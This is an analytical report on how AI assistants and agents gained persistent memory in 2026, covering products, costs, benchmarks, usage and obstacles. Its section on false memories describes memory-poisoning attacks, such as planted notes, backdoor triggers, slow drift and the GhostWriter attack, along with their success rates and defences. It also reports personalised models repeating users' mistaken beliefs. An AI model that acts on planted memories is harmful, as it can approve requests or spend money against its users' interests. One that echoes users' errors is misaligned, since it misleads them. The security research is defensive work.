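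The translator's calculation shows why memory could serve this purpose. If an insurer's agents have stored 2,000 lessons like the one about late photographs, and an employee needs 15 minutes to explain each to a rival supplier's agents, switching takes 500 hours of work. If the new agents save ten hours a week compared with the old ones, the insurer recovers that time after 50 weeks. By then, its old supplier will probably have released several new models.

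Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* warns that these costs compound as a business builds more workflows and agents around one model. US government agencies may face a similar problem. In August 2025 they got access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency, and Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, fears that prices will rise steeply once agencies depend on the products. Garland's example of how expensive dependence on a supplier can become is a Microsoft contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs worth $930 million a year, though that contract is unrelated to AI memory.

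The insurer's position is not as bad as the calculation suggests. Its claims files stay in its own databases, where a new agent could read them and relearn some of what the old one had learned. Companies also remember being locked in by earlier suppliers. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, finds that businesses use several AI providers at once, probably for this reason.

OpenAI stresses that Frontier uses open standards and works with agents from other suppliers. But its announcement doesn't promise that customers can export the memories to another platform, so a cautious customer would want the contract to guarantee it.

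Other suppliers sell memory software that writes what an agent learns into a database the customer owns. Activant Capital, an investment firm, calls accumulated memory one of the last real switching costs in business software and expects such products to remove that cost. Investors in memory start-ups profit if customers fear being locked in, so this claim warrants as much caution as the AI companies' claims. The design does address lock-in, though, because a customer who owns the record can let another agent read it.

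### Subscriptions, shopping and advertisements

Memory could also persuade people to pay. ChatGPT's wider memory and Claude's memory both started as paid features, but neither stayed exclusive to subscribers for long. Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026) announced that Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube, was now free for everyone in the United States.

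Subscribers mostly pay for things other than memory. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) identifies the main attraction as being able to ask smarter models more questions. Free users could send ChatGPT's default model ten messages every five hours, while a $20 subscription allowed up to 1,280 a day. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, but nothing suggests that many of them signed up for memory. Competition seems to make memory a free feature before companies can charge more for it.

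Shopping is a newer possible source of revenue. An agent that remembers a user's shoe size, address and budget can buy a pair of shoes without asking for these details, and the company that owns the agent could charge the shop a commission. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can already pay at online shops and turn a saved recipe into a grocery list, though Meta's announcement of Muse doesn't mention commissions. Fideres expects companies whose agents direct a lot of spending to gain power over merchants, for instance to forbid them to offer lower prices elsewhere.

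Meta says Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on the virtual computer where it runs, with the company's ad systems, even though advertising is Meta's main business and would be the most obvious use of remembered details. Meta also plans a version in which only the user holds the key to that data, so even Meta couldn't read it.

The promise about advertising doesn't cover training. Meta may train its models on people's interactions unless they opt out. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts when a setting is on. Google doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, according to AI Central's *From Chatbot to Coworker*, but that may still allow training on questions to Gemini and its answers, which may contain details from an email.

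Companies have a reason to be careful with such data. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than half the price of a typical subscription. People often pay less in practice than they say they would, but a company that lost its users' trust would also lose the information that makes memory useful. Meta's own statement is evidence that advertising isn't the immediate reason for Muse's memory, though Meta could change its policy once Muse is popular.

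### Which motive has the best evidence

The best-supported motive is competition for users who don't want to start over with a new assistant. Google and Anthropic both built tools for this problem, which suggests they think it is real. Sanglaji acknowledged that beginning with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". The companies may overestimate the problem, since the card data show that most paying customers leave within a year anyway.

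The forecast depends more on what companies believe about memory than on whether they are right. A company that fears losing users to a rival with memory will add it even if memory has no effect on how long users stay. Once several companies offer memory, none can easily charge for it. This competition explains the spread of assistant memory quite well.

It explains less about agents. The motive is probably stronger there, because a business has far more to lose by starting again, but the evidence so far is mainly OpenAI's sales material and a list of early customers. Renewals would be more convincing, particularly from customers who had tried Frontier's agents both with and without memory.

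## 2026: memory reaches free users and always-on agents

Competition had made assistant memory a common free feature by the spring of 2026. Over the rest of the year, companies worked on keeping stored memories accurate, and they began to sell personal agents that continue working after the user closes the app. These were the main releases:

| 2026 | System | What it keeps | Who could use it at launch |
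|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude's memory | Facts about the user | Free users as well as subscribers |
| April | Memory in Claude Managed Agents | What an agent learns as it works | Developers |
| May | Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents | Patterns from many sessions | Developers who request access |
| June | ChatGPT's new memory system | A written profile of the user | US Plus and Pro subscribers, with free users to follow |
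| 8 September | Meta's Muse | Details about the user and data from connected services | People in the US, mostly free |
| 29 September | OpenAI's dots | The user's preferences and the context of ongoing projects | Pro subscribers and some businesses |
| October | Meta's Muse Wonder models | Details carried between conversations | Developers and subscribers to Muse Code |

Google has a similar personal agent, Gemini Spark.

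### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

An agent that keeps notes has to recognise which facts to write down, and it often can't tell that another agent has had the same difficulty. Anthropic tried to solve these problems in Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who build agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), memory lets each agent record what it learns while it works, and a scheduled process called dreaming revises those records between sessions.

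Suppose a law firm runs 30 agents that draft contracts, and its document converter drops the footnotes from old Word files. The process might go like this:

1. Five agents notice the missing footnotes, and each writes a note about them. Three others lose footnotes without noticing.
2. At the scheduled time, dreaming reads the records of past sessions along with the stored notes.
3. It looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences that a whole team shares. Here it finds all eight cases.
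4. It replaces the five notes with a single one that names the fault and a converter that works.
5. The developer reviews the change, or has already allowed dreaming to update the memory automatically.
6. The next agent that opens an old Word file reads the note and uses the other converter.

Dreaming reads the session records as well as the notes, so it can find mistakes that no agent wrote down. This partly makes up for an agent's poor judgement about what to record. But a wrong conclusion would also reach all 30 agents at once, which is a good reason to review changes before they take effect.

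This is clearly agent memory, and it starts from the events of agents' own work, which is what DeChant wanted them to remember. But it mostly produces general advice. An agent that reads the note about footnotes knows what to do, though it may not know which contract went wrong or when.

The only result Anthropic reported for dreaming comes from Harvey, a company that uses Managed Agents for legal drafting. Harvey's agents remembered ways around problems with particular file types and tools, and their completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's tests. Anthropic did not publish the test design, so it is unknown how many tasks the tests included or whether the comparison agents had ordinary memory or none.

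If the completion rate is the share of tasks that agents finish, a gain this large means the rate was below about 17% before, since it can't exceed 100%. Agents that fail five times out of six may be running into the same few obstacles. If a problem with one file type blocked most of 100 tasks and the agents finished only 12, a single note on how to open such files could raise that to 72. An agent that already finished half its tasks could at most double its rate.

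Harvey is also the only one of the four customers in the announcement that Anthropic describes as using dreaming. Another customer, Every, keeps its editorial rules and each user's writing style in memory, and an agent checks drafts against them. One reported result from a research preview is early evidence that the method works, but the method is still far from wide deployment.

### How ChatGPT rewrites its memories

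OpenAI also calls its background process dreaming, but the process reviews a user's chats instead of an agent's work. The version OpenAI released in June 2026 no longer depends on the list of saved notes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this version writes a profile in prose, with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel.

The profile changes as time passes. If a user mentions a coming trip, the profile may include "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without the user asking. In Hu and colleagues' terms, ChatGPT now handles evolution itself instead of leaving it to the user.

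The new sentence includes what happened, where and when, which are the three parts of DeChant's test for episodic memory. But the event happened to the user, and ChatGPT was only told about it, so the sentence is still a fact about the user.

Users can read a summary of the profile, correct it, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The summary gives only the highlights, and users who want more detail have to ask the chatbot. This makes the profile harder to check than the old list, which users could read line by line.

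OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on questions that require memory. The 2025 system combined saved notes with the first version of dreaming.

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | unknown | 71.3% |
| Staying current as time passes | unknown | 52.2% | 75.1% |

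In the tests of recall, failures fell from 58.5% to 17.2%, a difference users would notice. The system still failed to follow preferences in 29% of cases, and it got a quarter of answers wrong when the passage of time mattered. Those rates would be too high for someone who relies on ChatGPT to remember an allergy.

OpenAI designed the tests itself, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether the same model answered the questions for all three systems. If newer models answered for the newer systems, some of the improvement may come from better use of the same stored information. The scores are also for ChatGPT Plus and Pro, and the free version may score lower.

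### Why a lower cost matters for free users

Dreaming has to process free users' chats as well as subscribers', so each free user adds to its cost without adding subscription revenue. OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, and said this made a wider release practical.

ChatGPT's current size gives a rough idea of the effect. The service has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 11 free users for each subscriber. If dreaming cost the same amount c for every user, offering it to everyone would cost 12 times as much as offering it only to subscribers:

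(100 million × c + 1,100 million × c) / (100 million × c) = 12

With the cost for free users cut to a fifth, the ratio is much lower:

(100 million × c + 1,100 million × c / 5) / (100 million × c) = 3.2

The actual ratio is probably different, because free users may chat less and OpenAI had fewer subscribers in June. Still, adding free users would cost about two extra dollars, instead of eleven, for each dollar spent on subscribers. This supports one of DeChant's unstated premises, that memory would be affordable outside the laboratory.

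In June, OpenAI promised the new system to users of the Free and Go plans "over the coming weeks". It is unconfirmed whether all of them have it yet. Free users already had older forms of memory, so the new system mainly affects the quality of the memory they get.

### Personal agents that stay on

An always-on agent needs persistent memory more than a chatbot does. If someone asks the agent to watch for a cheaper flight and then closes the app, the agent has to remember the route, the budget and what it has already found.

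Meta built Muse to run on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the company's data centres. The machine also stores the user's data and the login details for any connected services. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and it asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something. It remembers details the user mentioned only once. For example, it can recall which friends don't eat certain foods before it sends invitations to a dinner party. The user can tell it to forget particular things.

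Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, which the user can inspect. This is close to a dated log, which would count as episodic memory under DeChant's test. But Meta presents the record as a way for people to check on the agent, and doesn't say whether Muse consults it before acting again.

OpenAI launched its competitor, dots, three weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents", each with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot remembers preferences by using context from the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). It also carries context between services, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. When it has no assigned task, it looks through connected apps for ways to help,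 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. In this mode it can read but can't send messages or change anything.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a lower price for a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-matching policy and, with the user's approval, starts a refund request. To do this, it needs information on what the user bought, where and when. If the dot made the purchase itself and kept a record, that record would be episodic memory in DeChant's sense. If it instead finds the receipt in the user's email, it only needs access to the inbox.

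Users have less control over a dot's memory than over ChatGPT's. They can ask a dot not to use something, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found that they can't delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, they have to delete the dot. ChatGPT still keeps its own chats, files and memories, so a replacement dot might pick up the same unwanted detail from an old conversation.

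Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Docs and Sheets, even when the user's device is off. For instance, it can follow a standing instruction to update a spreadsheet with information from emails. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* groups it with Muse and dots as a persistent agent. Google also planned to replace Gems, versions of Gemini that users customise for particular jobs, with Skills from November. A Skill is a set of reusable instructions that Gemini can apply when it recognises a suitable task. Skills resemble the procedures that MACLA learns from earlier runs, except that Skills converted from Gems contain instructions the user wrote.

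All three products are agents that keep information between sessions, so they satisfy a broad reading of DeChant's forecast. It is harder to tell whether they have agent memory in the narrower sense. Meta and OpenAI mostly advertise memory of preferences, plans and other details about the user. Remembering the context of an ongoing project comes closer to agent memory, because that context has to include what the agent has already done. Neither company offers much evidence that its personal agent learns from mistakes, as Harvey's agents reportedly do.

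### Who pays for an agent that never stops

Meta and OpenAI handled the cost of these agents differently. OpenAI began with high-paying customers, and individuals at first needed a Pro plan, which costs $100 a month. On 19 November it extended dots to its Business Standard plan and began testing them with a small group of Plus subscribers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On 2 December it opened them to all Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to eligible plans in Europe. Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI had no date for offering them to free users.

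Cheaper computing helped make this expansion possible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a month earlier, an OpenAI executive had described dots as "compute-heavy" and said that a mass release would need much better efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to less expensive models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on difficult everyday tasks. Dreaming had also started with subscribers and reached a wider public once OpenAI had reduced the cost.

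Meta made Muse free for most purposes from the start and covered the cost itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that he wanted to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. He also called computing power the main limit on releasing it worldwide, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Only people in the United States and Canada could use it then.

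These costs cover everything the agents do, including browsing and long chains of reasoning, and neither company has separated out memory's share. Still, people can't use an agent's memory if they can't afford the agent, or if its maker can't afford to offer it in their country.

### Muse Wonder and MemoryBench

In October, Meta released two more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, with what it calls Active Memory. Meta defines this as the ability to "carry what matters to you across conversations" and recall details relevant to the current task. Developers and subscribers to Muse Code got the models first. Meta planned to use Muse Wonder in the Muse agent later, starting with paying users.

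Meta describes Active Memory as an ability of the models, but the remembered details are probably stored outside them. Such features generally work this way, according to the French technology site Clubic.

Meta measured this ability with MemoryBench, a test its own engineers designed. A model receives a conversation of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens that contains irrelevant exchanges and details that contradict or update earlier ones. For instance, a user might say that 80 people are coming to her wedding, discuss a friend's wedding with 120 guests, ask about a broken printer, and mention much later that her own guest list is down to 65. If she then asks how many chairs to hire, the model should answer 65. Another language model grades each answer.

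Muse Wonder scored higher than the three OpenAI and Anthropic models that Meta compared it with. Muse Wonder Full scored 0.86 out of 1 on Meta's internal recall tests, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*. Meta didn't adapt its instructions or tools to the competing models, so those models might have done better in their makers' own products.

The length of MemoryBench's conversations is a bigger limitation. A Meta researcher said at the launch that the company wanted the model to remember things for "days, weeks, months". For someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, 100,000 tokens is 20 days of conversation, and a million-token context window could hold ten times that much. If the models could read the whole conversation before they answered, MemoryBench measures careful reading and provides little evidence about whether a system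 stored the right things.

Rereading a user's whole history for every question is too expensive to replace memory in a free product. Meta charges developers $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. At that price, a question that requires reading 100,000 tokens costs 40 cents, and ten such questions a day would cost about $120 a month before any discount for reused text. Meta's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. With a system that retrieves only 2,000 relevant tokens, the input for each question would cost less than a cent.

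Results were much worse on a test that covers a longer period. *When memory spans months*, from the avatar company Genies, describes tests in which information arrives over many separate conversations and gradually becomes outdated. Genies tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and six systems built specifically for memory, and spot-checked some newer models. The best scored only in the low 20s out of 100 when they had to remember information over three months. Only Claude Fable 5 scored any points on questions that required several steps of reasoning about changing information.

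This is also a company's own test, and GPT-6 Astra and Muse Wonder might do better on it. The two scores measure different things, so 0.86 and the low 20s can't be compared directly. But the contrast is a reason to doubt that good recall over a simulated two weeks carries over to several months of real use.

### How many people use memory

Most of the evidence that assistant memory is widespread comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI counted one billion monthly users in June and 1.2 billion weekly users in December. Because the December figure is weekly, it implies more regular use as well as growth.

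The number of these people who have memory switched on is unknown. OpenAI came closest to giving a figure in June, when it mentioned problems that arise when it applies memory to "hundreds of millions of users". That sounds like a count of people with memory, but OpenAI may have been describing ChatGPT's overall size.

The missing number would have to be extremely low to change the conclusion. Even if memory were off or unavailable for nine out of ten weekly users, 120 million people would still use ChatGPT with memory every week. It seems unlikely that so many users would turn memory off, since doing so takes effort and many people never open the settings.

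Weekly use of memory is harder to measure, because a person can have memory on and not benefit from it. Translating a menu or converting ounces to grams, for example, doesn't require ChatGPT to know anything about the user. OpenAI would have to count how many people receive at least one answer a week that draws on stored information. It could probably do this from its own records, but no such figure is public.

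The best figures for agents are for Muse. Around the beginning of October, more than 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million used it in some way. Later that month, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is consistent with an estimate of 10.9 million downloads by the research firm Sensor Tower.

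The figures of 3 million weekly users and 10 million accounts come from different dates, and the number of accounts was still growing quickly between them, so they don't show that 30% of account holders use Muse every week. Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of users were active every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. If he meant a quarter of all account holders, that is about 2.5 million people a day.

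Those are impressive numbers for a product less than two months old. Still, of the roughly 380 million people in the United States and Canada, under 1% used Muse weekly in early October, and under 3% had an account later that month. ChatGPT has about 400 times as many weekly users worldwide as Muse had in early October.

Zuckerberg added that the earliest users had become more likely to stay the longer they used the agent. That might be because Muse remembers more about them over time. It would also happen if people who disliked Muse quit in the first few days, leaving its keenest users.

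The numbers of people who use dots and Gemini Spark are unknown. At most, ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers have access to dots, and the true figure is probably lower because some of them may be on the cheaper Go plan, which doesn't include dots. By 5 December, Plus subscribers had had general access for only three days.

Coding agents may be the most important gap, because programmers were among the first to let agents keep notes on their own work. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but Mediasat notes that the company didn't separate consumers from businesses. The total also doesn't show how many customers use Claude Code, or how many let it carry notes from one week to the next.

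Surveys of AI use at work suggest how far agents with memory could have spread among employers. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

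The two surveys count different things, since one large company can employ as many people as thousands of small ones. Both include any use of AI, from a persistent agent to a chatbot that fixes the grammar of an email. About three quarters of US businesses don't use AI at all, so they can't be using agents with memory. A much larger share of software companies use AI, so agent memory could be widely used there and still be rare elsewhere.

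The table covers the three steps of wide deployment for each kind of memory. Muse and dots count as agent memory here because they keep track of their own tasks, though much of what they remember is about the user.

| | Offered by default | Switched on | Used at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant memory | Yes, to most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, with exceptions by plan and region | Unknown, probably hundreds of millions | Unknown |
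| Agent memory | In Muse in the US and Canada, and in dots on ChatGPT Enterprise | Unknown; more than 10 million people had set up Muse by late October | More than 3 million for Muse around 1 October; unknown for dots, Gemini Spark and coding agents |
| Weight learning | Not in any of these products | Unknown | Unknown |

The row for agent memory depends heavily on how to classify Muse. If only records of an agent's own mistakes and methods count as agent memory, the figures for Muse no longer apply, and the clearest remaining example is Claude Managed Agents, whose number of users is also unknown.

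## What slows deployment: errors, attacks, privacy and blocked access

DeChant's forecast assumed that memory would work well enough for people to accept it, and that no law or security failure would stop it. These assumptions have mostly held for chatbots with memory, which have probably reached hundreds of millions of people despite known faults. They are less likely to hold for agents, because a wrong memory that would lead a chatbot to give a bad answer may lead an agent to spend money or delete files before anyone notices.

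### Memories that go out of date

An agent's memories can go out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers its user's usual airline. If the user has since changed airlines, the agent may book the old one, even when the current conversation contains the right answer.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such memories can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. They built a stream of 160 tasks in which an agent has to choose the right tool, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. The rule stays the same at first, then changes slightly, then reverses, and finally returns to its original form. The agent has to learn the rule from the results of its choices. The researchers ran 50 versions of the stream with each of several kinds of memory.

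While the rule held, an agent that only added memories did well. During the reversal, the success rates were:

| What the agent does with its memories | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only adds new ones | 0.210 |
| Overwrites an old one when a different choice succeeds | 0.210 |
| Has no memory | 0.309 |
| Clears its memory after failures | 0.796 |
| Retires memories that stop working (TEPA) | 0.950 |

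The agent that only added memories had a success rate of 0.210, about a third lower than the 0.309 it would have had without any. Overwriting didn't help, because the program replaced an old memory only after a different tool had succeeded, and an agent that follows its old memory rarely tries a different tool.

TEPA counts how often later evidence has supported each memory (s) and contradicted it (f). It estimates the chance that the memory is still valid as:

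q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the memory if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would react slowly. A memory that had worked ten times would survive 24 failures in a row, since 11/36 is still slightly above 0.3. A second rule therefore retires the memory once fewer than 34% of recent attempts have succeeded. Retired memories go into an archive, where the agent no longer retrieves them but people can still inspect them.

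The tool test used fixed rules in place of a language model. A real model might notice repeated failures and stop trusting its notes, so 0.21 is better evidence of how the damage arises than of how large it would be in a product. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model in a separate test of questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89.0% with TEPA. Overwriting the old fact also gave 89.0%. Replacing the old note is enough if a user says they now eat fish, but TEPA's extra mechanisms are useful when an agent has to infer the change from its own failures.

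Memory may not improve an agent's performance even when the agent tests each memory before relying on it. In a test with changing user preferences, an agent that added memories but never changed or removed them scored 0.138 after the preferences reversed, while an agent without memory scored 0.837. A version of TEPA that tries out each new memory before relying on it scored 0.872 after the reversal. Over the whole test, however, it did no better than the agent without memory, probably because the current session already contained most of what the agent needed.

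Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the system retrieves an outdated memory, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. If an agent retrieves outdated memories in 20% of its tasks and follows them half the time, it loses 10 percentage points. Memory is still worthwhile if the correct ones add more than that.

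In ordinary office work, memory may well help even when some of it is out of date. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by querying a company's database. Memory raised the pass rate from 39% to between 61% and 73%, and it cut the agent's costs from $3.38 to about $2 or less, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the database was organised. In another test, the database changed partway through. An agent without memory scored 0.215, and one with notes from its past runs scored 0.500. The score was 0.565 when a separate process checked the notes against the live database. These scores include work done before the change, so they don't isolate its effect. But a new database layout probably leaves many old notes correct, whereas Zhou and colleagues reversed the one fact their agent needed.

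Agents also sometimes ignore correct memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system retrieved the correct, current value in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval made almost no difference. When the researchers added outdated records, only one of the memory systems did worse by more than chance could easily explain, though the experiment was small.

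Simple baselines often outperform memory systems, and the survey by Ding and colleagues devotes a section to this. In the REMem experiments, a model that read the full text beat the best competing memory system on all four tests. According to Ding and colleagues, a memory system can lose to a baseline when an old summary matches a question more closely than fresh evidence does, or when consolidation drops the exact date or account number that a later task requires.

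Companies have added memory to chatbots despite these problems. OpenAI released its 2026 system even though the system got a quarter of the answers wrong in tests where the passage of time mattered. For agents, the errors limit what companies let them do alone. Muse and dots both ask for approval before they spend money, which gives the user a chance to notice a mistake such as the wrong airline.

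### Personal history and wrong answers

Accurate records of what a user has said can also cause errors. If someone has often written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that reads those chats may repeat the mistake when asked for the capital. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect.

In the researchers' best-known experiment, small language models played students and larger ones played teachers. The researchers removed the questions that a student could already answer and drew 100 from the rest. Each student discussed a question with either a personalised teacher, which had access to a user's history, or a teacher without that access, before giving a final answer. Across eight pairs of models, the students of personalised teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average. This figure measures what the students learned from their teachers,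 although Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reported it as a fall in the accuracy of the personalised models.

The teachers' own errors could be much larger. On a test that mixes personal and factual questions, personalised models answered only 9% to 40% of the factual ones correctly, and they became less accurate as they received more of the user's history. Sun and colleagues propose a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model to estimate whether the history is distorting an answer. When it detects distortion, the program removes the history's influence. With this correction, the models answered 58% to 85% of the factual questions correctly and lost less than four points on the personal ones. In the teaching experiment, the correction recovered about two thirds of the loss.

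The models were small and dated from 2024, and no people took part, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The correction also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI and Google have for their own models but their customers don't. This problem is unlikely to slow adoption much, because people rarely notice an error that agrees with what they already believe.

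### False memories planted by outsiders

An agent that reads emails and web pages may save false information that an outsider planted in them. In a later session, it retrieves that information and treats it as something it learned itself. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. For example, a false note that a certain person's requests are already approved has no effect until that person makes a request.

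A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attack sequences, according to an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. They compared four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In a backdoor attack, the planted information stays inactive until a particular situation arises. In slow drift, the agent's behaviour changes gradually. Both could escape tests that examined one step at a time. Some agents looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. The researchers conclude that testers should follow an agent over many interactions. Their article reports no success rates and no tests of defences.

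*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why checking a single exchange isn't enough. The agent does nothing harmful when it saves the false information, and the attacker's text may be long gone by the time the agent acts. Later memory updates can also renew the false entry.

Researchers at New Mexico State University developed *GhostWriter*, an attack that adds false information to an agent's memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), they tested it on several agents that had been given clean memories of a five-day working week. The agents stored the false information in 98% of attempts on average, and the attacks took effect about 60% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before saving it, sometimes failed to store the false information. But rewriting is an unreliable defence, since ExpeL was still very vulnerable to the attack as a whole.

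*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, don't cover memory poisoning. A company that wants its assistant to save more facts without being asked therefore has to accept a greater risk of attack or build new defences.

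Several defences exist, none of them complete:

- The GhostWriter researchers propose a system that screens memories and applies stricter rules to them. It reduced the attack's success considerably, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, which gives no figure.
- A warning that a stored note came from another agent cut one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, as AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, reports.
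- AAIF recommends recording who wrote each note and when, checking whether it is out of date, and limiting what the agent may use it for. A note that helps an agent explain some code shouldn't be enough to authorise a change to a live system.

The second result is a large improvement, but it leaves too much risk for an agent that meets many bad notes. If each of ten notes independently had a one-in-three chance of misleading the agent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

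1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 98%

A milder form of memory poisoning, closer to hidden advertising than to theft, is already in use outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) described attempts by companies to plant favourable memories of themselves in people's assistants so that the assistants would later recommend them. The evidence for more harmful attacks, such as GhostWriter, comes from experiments. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November that researchers are warning about the threat, but the threat doesn't seem to have delayed any major launch. One expensive incident could quickly change that, especially among businesses. The risk is already a good reason to keep agents with memory away from payments and live systems unless a person approves each action.

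### What privacy law requires of a memory

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and, with some exceptions, to make the company erase it. The company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. It also must state its purpose and keep no more data than that purpose requires.

*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, argues that memory shared across services makes all of these rules harder to apply. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later the user applies for disability accommodations, and the agent draws on the earlier request to recommend insurance cover. The user had consented only to the search for a therapist, and the company could hardly have specified the later use in advance. Keeping only necessary data is also difficult,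 because it is unclear which details a future task will require.

Deleting information becomes difficult once the system has summarized it. Suppose a user deletes a chat in which she mentioned chemotherapy. A background process may already have added to her profile that she prefers morning appointments because of her treatment, and an agent may have copied that reason into a calendar entry. Ding and colleagues observe that deletion often stops a system from retrieving a record without erasing the information. They want deletion to cover every copy and summary made from the original.

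Like rollback, deletion requires a record of which summaries came from which chats. If a profile draws on 200 chats and the user deletes one, the safest method is to rewrite the profile from the other 199, which takes almost as much work as writing it the first time. Memories are even harder to remove from backups and training data, and Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, doubt that users can trust a promise to remove them from all of these places. TEPA's archive helps people find out why an agent made a mistake, but it also keeps entries that users may want erased, such as a false diagnosis they have corrected.

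Expiry dates on stored memories would limit how much a company can leak, but they could also delete something important. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy for privacy, forgets having done so, and months later lets the agent order lunch without knowing about the allergy.

Businesses have further reasons to forbid retention. An agent that has worked on a merger might reveal details to a colleague who isn't supposed to know about it. Frazier and Joseph also ask whether an employee's agent could carry confidential information to a new employer. In regulated industries, a company may have to show an auditor what its agent knew and who is liable for the agent's decisions. OpenAI leaves the newer memory off in ChatGPT for Healthcare until an administrator enables it, which is consistent with these concerns. The number of companies that ban retention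 altogether is unknown.

Of these obstacles, privacy has most clearly delayed memory features. ChatGPT's April 2025 memory change and Google's import tool were both unavailable in much of Europe at first, in OpenAI's case because of regulatory reviews. Elsewhere, the law mostly affects which controls a product must offer. A law professor at Gachon University told Kyunghyang Shinmun that agents would inevitably accumulate personal data, but that users should be able to see what an AI has stored and delete what they don't want.

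### Websites that block agents

An agent that remembers its user's travel habits may still be unable to book a flight. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred AI agents from its website and app unless they have written permission. The rule covers searches as well as purchases and applies even if a person supervises the agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. People may still use AI to plan a trip if it doesn't access United's site or app.

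United Airlines argued that sharing login details with an agent could expose sensitive information, and that agents might buy things or spend frequent-flyer miles by mistake. It also pointed out that a person has to confirm at check-in that their luggage contains nothing dangerous. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason too, saying he didn't want "another middleman". An analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* said that flight searches cost airlines money, and that United probably didn't want to pay for a surge of searches by bots.

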